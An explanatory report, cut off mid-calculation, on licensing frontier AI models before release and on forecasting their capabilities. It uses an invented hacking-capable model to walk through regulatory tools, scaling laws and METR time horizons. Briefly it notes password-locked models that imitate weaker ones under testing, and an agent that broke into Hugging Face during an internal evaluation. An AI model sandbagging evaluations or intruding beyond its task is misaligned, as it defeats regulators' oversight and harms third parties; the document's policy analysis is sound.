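# Licensing frontier AI models before release, and forecasting their capabilities

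## What a license before release means, and why its timing is disputed

Pre-deployment licensing of frontier AI is a proposal to bar companies from releasing the most capable general-purpose AI models until a public authority has found their risks acceptable. Capability forecasting means trying to predict an AI model's abilities before anyone has built or tested it. Forecasting matters to licensing because the authority would have to choose which models to examine, and for which dangers, while it still had little evidence. Supporters of licensing compare it to the approval that a new drug or a new type of aircraft needs. Opponents expect it to hold back useful products to prevent harms that may never occur. A third group would require safety tests but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

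### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and translate a contract, unlike a system built to recommend videos. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, limits the term to highly capable models that could do severe harm, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition covers possible harm because many of the paper's proposed checks have to take place before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper concedes that this definition is too loose for regulatory use. It suggests training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a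 model, as a first filter, but notes that good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it. The company can offer a chatbot or sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Either way, the developer keeps control of the model and can withdraw it. The company can also publish the trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter and nobody can recall. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and a license for release does not cover it, although such use can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch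 Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

A pre-deployment license is permission from a public authority that a developer needs to lawfully release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft, calls the general form "approval regulation". Under approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The applicant therefore bears the burden of proof, and the product stays off the market while the regulator decides.

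Such a license covers one model, but a license can also cover a company, as a bank charter does. Rep. Pramila Jayapal proposed something close to that in October 2026. Under her framework, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

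A capability evaluation tests what an existing model can do, while a capability forecast estimates what a future or untested model will be able to do, and when. *Certified Safe* would have developers submit estimates of how a model's capabilities will progress before the regulator lets training begin. Forecasts can also cover the whole field. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill promoted by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian body for testing AI models, to monitor how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. This monitoring would supply a series of measurements from which forecasts could be made.

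### From registration to license

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which finds security flaws in software better than anything on the market. Defenders and attackers both want this skill, and the company plans to sell access from 1 May. Legislators could regulate Heron in several ways, which public debate often fails to distinguish.

| Tool | What Heron's developer must do | Can officials stop the release on 1 May? |
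|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority that Heron exists, and how the company trained it | No |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan and test results; report serious incidents | No, though they can punish false or missing statements |
| Audit | Let an outside examiner check whether the company kept to its plan | No, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad finding |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; the company may lend Heron to government testers | No |
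| Mandatory testing | Hand Heron over for testing before release | Only until the tests are complete |
| Blocking power | Obey an order if one comes | Yes, if they act in time and can justify the order |
| License | Apply, submit evidence and wait for approval | Yes, by refusing or by not yet deciding |
| Liability | Pay for harm that a court attributes to Heron | No; the court acts after the harm |

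American law has so far adopted the lighter tools. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Audits are for now only a promise by six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy program for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

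The heavier tools also depend on these lighter ones. Officials cannot refuse Heron a license if they do not know it exists, and they cannot refuse fairly without a standard to judge it by. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat standards, and registration and reporting, as separate building blocks. They discuss enforcing the standards either through a supervisor that punishes violations or through a license.

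Voluntary testing is the hardest of the tools to classify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order states it authorizes no mandatory licensing, so Heron's developer could formally decline. But the same government may be a large customer of the company and may hold powers over its exports, so declining could hurt the company more than a month's delay would. Voluntary testing can then become de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases through pressure or other laws, without a licensing statute.

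Licensing and blocking power both let officials keep Heron off the market, but they have different effects when officials are slow. Suppose officials need three months, until August, to understand what Heron can do. Under a licensing law, no one can use the model until then, including people who would have used it to repair their own software. Under blocking power alone, the developer can sell Heron during those months, and officials have to build a case against a product customers already depend on. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would create this kind of power. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but developers would not need permission before release.

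Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful in advance, because harm could lead to a lawsuit. Nobody examines Heron in April, but if a criminal uses it in June to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims may sue the company. *Certified Safe* treats existing negligence law this way, as an extra cost that a firm adds to its risks. The incentive is weaker where the damage would exceed what the company could pay, or where nobody could trace it to the model. But liability doesn't require an official to judge a model before it has caused any harm, and a legislature can combine it with a license or any of the other tools.

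### The timing problem

A license is granted or refused just before release, and much of the dispute is about whether anybody knows enough at that point to decide. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is the classic statement of the general problem. While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply, but nobody can yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought people could not reliably predict a technology's social effects, so he recommended making decisions that can be corrected cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, rather than trying harder to predict.

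American drug regulation developed late, after drugs had caused harm. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress had favored drug safety legislation for some time, but it took the deaths to bring about the 1938 act, which required firms to submit evidence of safety. The act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety. This history can be read as a warning against waiting, or as evidence that good rules can be written only once a harm is known. The case for acting early is stronger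 for AI in one respect, because FDA inspectors could collect the 234 gallons of the drug that remained, whereas nobody can collect the copies of an open-weight model.

Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulating before release on two grounds, which match the two sides of Collingridge's dilemma. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so regulators may learn of them late. Models can also spread rapidly once released, which makes them harder to control. Anderljung and colleagues warn of overregulation as well as of moving too slowly. The first ground makes overregulation a risk, because if nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous, a regulator that acts in advance will stop some harmless ones.

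The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a faster version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge's dilemma can play out over decades, but an AI model's successor may be on sale before researchers have finished studying the original. Officials who wait for better evidence about one model may therefore have none about the next. A licensing authority would face a choice between two errors, refusing a model that should have been released (a false refusal) or approving one that should have been stopped (a false approval).

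In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

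That is close to a request for capability forecasts. If officials could tell in January that a model of Heron's size would probably find serious security flaws unaided, they could have testers and a standard ready by April. A forecast used this way can be fairly rough, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a mistaken ban. A forecast used to refuse a license would have to be far more accurate. Even a perfect forecast would address only the lack of knowledge, and would not make a released model easier to withdraw.

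### Where the proposal came from

Licensing entered the American debate in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In April, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, called for a licensing regime at a Senate Armed Services hearing. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the license. In September, Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. The license conditions would include several of the lighter tools, such as testing before deployment and incident reporting. *Certified Safe* lists all four men, along with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, among the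 public supporters of approval regulation.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that later became so concerned about overregulation that it opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Approval before release regained favor in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump pulled a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China, according to Just Security. The order he signed in June left review voluntary. Some support from industry also returned. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include independent safety tests and government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

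As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a license to release an AI model, and a second Just Security article argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. Yet the executive branch has controlled releases since June, when it used export-control law against an Anthropic model already on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework without publishing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. On 3 December Sen. Adam Schiff introduced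 the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it would put the current practice into law. Rival bills would let the government block dangerous models without a general licensing requirement. Democrats take control of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among lawmakers on which ideas could be included in a final law.

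## How a licensing regime would work, step by step

*Certified Safe*, the proposal based on aircraft certification, divides licensing into five phases and puts an imaginary Federal AI Administration in charge. The developer needs the regulator's agreement to move from each phase to the next. The developer of Heron, the invented model that finds security flaws, is aiming for release on 1 May, so the process begins the year before, while Heron is only a design.

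| Phase | What Heron's developer submits | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A report of the training compute it plans to use | Decides whether Heron needs a license |
| Before training | An application to train, with forecasts of Heron's abilities | Authorizes the training, or refuses |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for the final tests | Monitors the training and writes the list of safety requirements |
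| Showing compliance | Evidence that Heron meets each requirement | Checks the evidence, then approves the release with conditions or withholds approval |
| After release | Incident reports and results of repeated tests | Inspects, and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval |

*Certified Safe* suggests that a legislature could adopt these requirements in stages, starting with approval of releases and adding approval of training later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

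### Which models need a license

The developer acts first, by working out how much compute Heron's training will take. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Heron will have 400 billion parameters, and its developer plans to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

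6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron's training compute is above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below one of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, it would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the higher threshold. *Certified Safe* proposes 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which no existing model exceeded when the proposal appeared. Regulators could still examine a model below the threshold if its design or expected abilities were unusual. Without such an exception, Heron would go on sale unexamined. The rest of this example assumes that Congress has chosen 10^25.

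Compute appeals to legislators because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. A developer could report a false figure, or split the training between several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the easier problems. Few data centers can train a frontier model, and cloud companies could verify who their customers are, as banks do.

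A bigger difficulty is that a fixed threshold goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. In late 2023 Mistral 7B outperformed it with 7 billion. A company might match Heron a few years later with much less than 10^25 FLOP, and its model would need no license. Congress could lower the threshold, but the regulator would then have to process many models that pose no serious danger.

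The calculation also leaves out a lot of computing done after the first round of training. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favors successful attempts. A statute can count this computing, and *Certified Safe* counts all later training. But the simple formula no longer gives the total, because the model uses extra computing to produce its attempts.

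The computing done while a model is in use is even harder to cover. A customer might run Heron a thousand times on the same program and keep only the best result. Anderljung and colleagues list other ways to get more from a finished model, such as telling it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. All of these can make Heron more capable without adding to its training compute.

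Legislators can therefore combine a compute test with other tests. A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a start-up that has a powerful model and no customers yet. A test of spending on research and computing would cover that start-up, though it reveals little about a particular model. A capability test measures the danger directly, for example by checking whether Heron can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But officials cannot apply it until the model exists, unless they rely on a forecast.

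A law could combine the tests by giving officials some discretion. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), a self-published policy paper, proposes covering every model above 10^26 FLOP and letting regulators decide case by case between 10^24 and 10^26. They would look for signs such as a focus on advanced cyber operations, so Heron would be covered. The idea comes from American banking, where the Federal Reserve can choose which banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion face stricter requirements. This would make the threshold less arbitrary, but a developer in the middle band could not tell from the statute whether it needed a license. Officials could also use their discretion to favor one company over another.

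### Licensing the developer, the training run or the release

Congress also has to decide what the license permits. Under a developer license, officials would assess whether a company has good security, competent staff and sound procedures, and an approved company could then build several models. This lets officials exclude a reckless company before it builds anything dangerous. But a careful company can also produce a dangerous model, and a developer license alone would not stop it from releasing one.

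A training license covers one training run, and a release license covers one finished model. Officials have the most evidence when deciding on a release, because they can test the finished model. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that a release license may not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm.

One of their reasons is theft. A trained model is a computer file, so someone who copies Heron in March can use it before it is licensed in May. Developers also give unreleased models to paid testers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and release. Some models may never go on sale, because the company uses them to create other products. Finally, a regulator that can observe development will learn about new risks earlier and can adapt its rules.

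Governments already control some dangerous work before a product exists. Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under extra restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. A license to develop AI could similarly require developers to assess risks before each training run, keep a register of safety incidents and protect against theft.

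These reasons support security rules more strongly than they support a ban on training. Officials can inspect the locks and computers at a data center before Heron exists, but they can't yet test Heron itself. If they refused to let training start because Heron might become too good at hacking, they would be relying entirely on a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing of any kind for the riskiest AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and lighter measures seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of the day could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also suggest subsidies to help smaller companies pay for compliance.

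### Notice, permission to train and early tests

*Certified Safe* would require a license for both training and release. Heron's developer first talks informally with the regulator, then reports how much compute it plans to use. Because that amount exceeds the threshold, the regulator appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine-learning experts to oversee the case.

Next, the developer applies for permission to train Heron. It describes the model's design and training data, gives a timetable, and explains its safety measures and the security of its data centers. It must also forecast a range for Heron's performance at several points during training. Suppose it predicts that Heron will solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises halfway through, and 50 to 65 percent at the end. The board examines the reasoning behind these figures because the protections required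 during training depend on them.

A developer might give a low forecast to save money on security. *Certified Safe* tries to make this unprofitable. If Heron turns out more capable than predicted, the developer risks a pause in training and closer supervision. If the developer forecasts too high, it pays for protection it doesn't need. The scheme works only if forecasts are reasonably accurate, since otherwise an honest developer could be penalized for a surprise nobody could have foreseen.

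The regulator could grade the security of data centers by which attackers they can withstand, from ordinary criminals to foreign states. According to RAND research cited in *Certified Safe*, even large investments in security may fail to stop the best-equipped states. So the board might have to either forbid training the most capable models or accept some risk that they will be stolen.

Once training starts, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and tests it. Suppose the halfway checkpoint solves 55 percent of the hacking exercises, far above the predicted range. The developer has to revise its forecast for the finished model, and the regulator can demand stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model matching the world's best a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. The developer runs these tests itself, and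 *Certified Safe* warns that the developer might cut costs by running them less often than it promised.

### Writing the requirements

While Heron trains, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. Training a frontier model usually takes several months, so doing this work in parallel shortens the delay before release.

Aviation shows how precise such a list can be. One American rule requires a two-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet after takeoff to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Heron's skill at hacking would probably require a special condition too, but nobody yet has a numerical standard for it comparable to the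 1.2 percent climb gradient.

The regulator could write detailed rules or broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know what a speed limit allows, and the police can enforce it with a camera. The broader instruction also covers fog and ice, but drivers and police may disagree about what it means. For Heron, a detailed rule might set a maximum score on named hacking tests, while a principle might require that it not give attackers serious help.

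A maximum score gives Heron's developer more certainty and leaves officials less room for favoritism. But the developer could train Heron to do badly on the named tests without making it much safer, and the tests would soon be outdated. A principle lets the developer, which probably understands Heron better than the regulator does, find the best way to comply. But it also makes compliance harder to check, and allows a company with a high tolerance for risk to do too little.

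Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising companies closely and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. More detailed rules could follow as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that safety methods are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach may be better.

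A licensing agency with few experts might write bad rules, and it might also approve a developer's weak argument because nobody on its staff can see the flaw. A vague principle harms a developer more under a licensing law than under most other laws, since a disagreement about its meaning can keep the product off the market.

Ayobami wants risk levels defined more precisely from the start. Meta's safety framework, for instance, uses "significant uplift" toward a catastrophe as a criterion. If each company interprets such phrases for itself, one may hold back a model while another releases one that is equally dangerous. Ayobami would define each level with examples of what a model can do, and attach fixed consequences to each level. One proposed example is a model that lets a research team advance AI more than twice as fast as teams without it. A model would also reach a level by doing any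 unlisted task of similar difficulty or consequence, so officials would still have to use their judgment.

The regulator can use detailed rules for some requirements and principles for others. It already knows what a report of planned compute should contain, so it can set that out in detail. It knows much less about how to tell whether Heron would help an attacker, so a principle makes more sense there, at least at first. *Certified Safe* also leans toward principles in the early years, but recommends that every requirement be testable.

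### Testing and checking the evidence

The developer finishes Heron in early spring and runs the planned experiments. Some measure what Heron can do when testers try hard to bring out its abilities, using the tools and techniques customers would have. Others check whether its safeguards resist misuse. The developer submits each result as soon as it is ready and explains how it meets the requirement.

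*Certified Safe* proposes giving officials full access to the trained model, so that they don't have to rely on reports from the company with the most to gain. They would repeat a sample of the experiments, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and run their own private tests. Similarly, the FAA has its own pilots fly new aircraft. Ayobami would also require developers to hire outside auditors accredited by the government. This would add expertise, but auditors who depend on developers for income may be reluctant to give them bad news.

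The developer could still cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Regulators learned of the devices in August 2015, when an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told them. Similarly, researchers have shown that developers can "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters a password. A company could also submit one version of Heron and sell another. *Certified Safe* mentions possible technical checks against such substitution but counts it among the hardest problems to solve.

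*Certified Safe* also argues that companies will rarely cheat, because most of their profit comes from their newest models and they will soon need the regulator's approval again. That is plausible in ordinary years. But the paper also expects the temptation to cheat to be greatest when a company believes it is close to an immensely valuable system, which is also the kind of system the regulator would most need to examine.

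### Deciding what is safe enough

By April the board has its evidence and must decide whether Heron is safe enough. A legislature could tell the board to apply an absolute risk limit, to compare risks with benefits, or to judge a safety case written by the developer.

Under an absolute limit, no benefit can justify a risk above a fixed level. The FAA sets such a limit for commercial space launches. The expected number of casualties from hazards such as falling debris may not exceed one per 10,000 launches. Under a similar limit, Heron's developer would have to prove that the model's risk was low enough, which would require estimating how many criminals would use the model, how often its safeguards would fail and how much harm would follow. *Certified Safe* concludes that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of most AI risks, so a regulator that applied the limit strictly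 might have to refuse every application. If it were less strict, it would probably receive precise figures with little evidence to support them.

A regulator that weighs risks against benefits considers what the public would lose if it refused a license. Heron's developer would submit evidence that the model helps people repair their software, much as drug companies submit trials of effectiveness. Anderljung and colleagues think automated searches for security flaws could end up helping defenders more than attackers, provided defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The developer would therefore also need evidence about how quickly its customers fix flaws.

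Such a comparison requires more evidence than a risk limit, and some of it will be doubtful. The statute therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, Heron stays off the market when the burden is on the developer and goes on sale when it is on the regulator. The board would also have to weigh gains for some people against harm to others, because a hospital that never uses Heron could still be attacked by someone who does.

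A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for gaps in it. Engineers have used a standard notation to set out these arguments for aircraft, submarines and railways. The main claim goes at the top and is broken down into narrower claims until each one can be supported directly by evidence. Heron's main claim might be that selling access to vetted security firms will not noticeably increase successful attacks. To support this, the developer would have to show that its checks keep out other customers, that it can detect misuse and that thieves cannot copy the model.

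The developer can support these claims with different kinds of evidence, including experiments, security inspections and records from earlier models. It does not have to give a single figure for the risk, although *Certified Safe* describes a method that assigns a probability to each claim and combines them. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99.7 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 97 percent (0.997^10). To reduce the chance that any claim is false to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to be about 99.999 percent certain of each one.

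A safety case also leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so the legislature would still need a risk limit or a comparison with benefits to judge it by. *Certified Safe* mentions a compromise in which the legislature sets a level of risk that is clearly unacceptable and requires developers to make any risk below that level "as low as reasonably practicable". The board could then approve Heron without an exact probability, but it would have to decide which further precautions were worth their cost.

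None of these standards helps with a danger that nobody has thought of. *Certified Safe* describes writing a complete list of requirements as perhaps the most serious obstacle to licensing. Aviation regulators have learned what to check from decades of accidents, but frontier AI has existed for only a few years. Regulators may assume that future harms will resemble past ones, or overlook that two safeguards could fail together. Heron could pass every test for hacking and still be dangerous in a way that is not on the list.

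### Conditions, changes and revocation

If Heron fails a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence or reject the application in its current form. The developer can then alter Heron, but it would have to repeat many of the tests, so it might instead narrow the release, for instance by selling only to vetted security firms. In *Certified Safe*, the approval is a "model deployment card" that states how the developer may release the model, and any other release is illegal. Heron's card might require identity checks on customers, outside monitoring and an emergency shutdown procedure. Strict conditions could exclude a volunteer who maintains widely used software, but a criminal with a fake company might get past loose ones.

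The approval would not expire, but the regulator and the developer would keep testing Heron with the latest techniques. This is necessary even if the developer does not change the model. Anderljung and colleagues note that users often discover abilities the developer did not know about, and that better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. The developer would also have to report harmful incidents and admit inspectors.

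Many updates will be repairs. If a customer finds a way around Heron's safeguards in June, the developer will want to retrain the model within days, and waiting for a full new review would leave the weakness open for longer. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer notify the regulator and normally continue sales, with further tests depending on the size of the change. The regulator would need to be clear about when an update amounts to a new model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a new application by making a large improvement in small steps.

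Suppose that in July criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, and the regulator finds that the developer had stopped checking customers' identities. The regulator can fine the company, suspend the approval or revoke it. The FAA used a similar power when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in early 2024. *Certified Safe* notes that drug companies make almost all recalls voluntarily, because selling a dangerous drug would ruin them, whereas an AI developer may profit from keeping an unsafe model on sale. That is a reason to let the regulator force a developer to withdraw a model. Officials may still hesitate to do so, since customers will depend on Heron by then.

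The danger would continue after revocation if the company secretly kept using Heron itself. *Certified Safe* would require approval for internal deployment too, but it expects violations to be very hard to detect because nobody outside the company would see the model, so it recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already runs such a program and awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

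## How capabilities are forecast, and where a regulator could use the forecasts

*Certified Safe* requires a forecast before training, which Heron's developer can make by extrapolating from small models of the same design. Outsiders can compare Heron with models already on sale, extend an industry-wide trend, or ask people who follow the field. These methods need less confidential information but reveal less about Heron in particular.

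### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, its data or its training compute.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known example in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

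loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, but 1.69 would remain however large they became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For Heron, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08, or about 1.82. This figure is only illustrative, because Heron is about 25 times larger than the largest models in the fit and the constants depend on the training text. A real developer would train a series of small models on Heron's own data, fit new constants and extend the curve, for a small fraction of the full run's cost.

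The answer would be of little use to an official. A loss of 1.82 means that Heron gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 16 percent. Doubling the training text would raise this to 16.4 percent. Neither figure shows whether Heron can break into a hospital's network, because the loss is an average over recipes, court judgments and computer code, while hacking depends on a small part of what the model has learned.

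Skills that need many correct steps in a row are especially hard to infer from the loss. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of attacks (0.8^20). At 90 percent it succeeds in 12 percent, and at 98 percent in 67 percent. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score. The formula also covers only the first round of training, and much of Heron's hacking skill may come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

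### Predicting scores from other models

A forecaster can also predict the test score itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on short Python programming problems from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

For the programming problems, small models' success rates are close to zero, so OpenAI extrapolated from logarithms instead. It took the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged these, and found that the size of the average shrank in a regular way as compute grew. If a model improves from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 100, its success rate still looks close to zero on an ordinary chart, but the logarithm has halved. However, OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved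 at least once in a large number of attempts. If small versions of Heron never complete an attack, their developer has no data to extrapolate from.

Only a developer can train such a series of small models. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a way around this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using about 100 models that were already public. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarize most of the differences between them. Ruan and colleagues then fitted two relationships:

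capability = a + b × log(training compute)

score on a harder task = an S-shaped function of capability

The constants a and b differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. All the families share the same S-shaped curve, so data from every public model helps to fit it.

An agency could use this method without seeing any company's secrets. It would plot the hacking scores of existing models against their general capability, estimate Heron's capability from earlier models by the same developer, and read the expected hacking score off the curve. The estimate would be poor if the developer had changed its training methods, since the old values of a and b would no longer hold. It would also be poor if Heron had received special security training that left its other scores unchanged.

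### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how the best models improve from one release to the next, without considering compute. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks with results that a computer can check, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours.

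METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and the fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also gives the formula for the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time:

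80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80 percent horizon of roughly one hour. On the same curve, it would have about a 15 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task, so a model could still do harm through tasks longer than its horizon. An attacker could try several times, but this helps less than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

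The horizon refers to how long tasks take people who don't know the job well, not how long the model works, which is usually less. When Kwa and colleagues compared how long different people took to repair METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) used 228 tasks and newer models, and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

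### A worked forecast

Suppose a regulator decides that any model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, must undergo a detailed review. The 40-hour trigger is invented and appears in no law. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, at 320 minutes. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, so:

doublings needed = log2(2,400 / 320) = log2(7.5) ≈ 2.9

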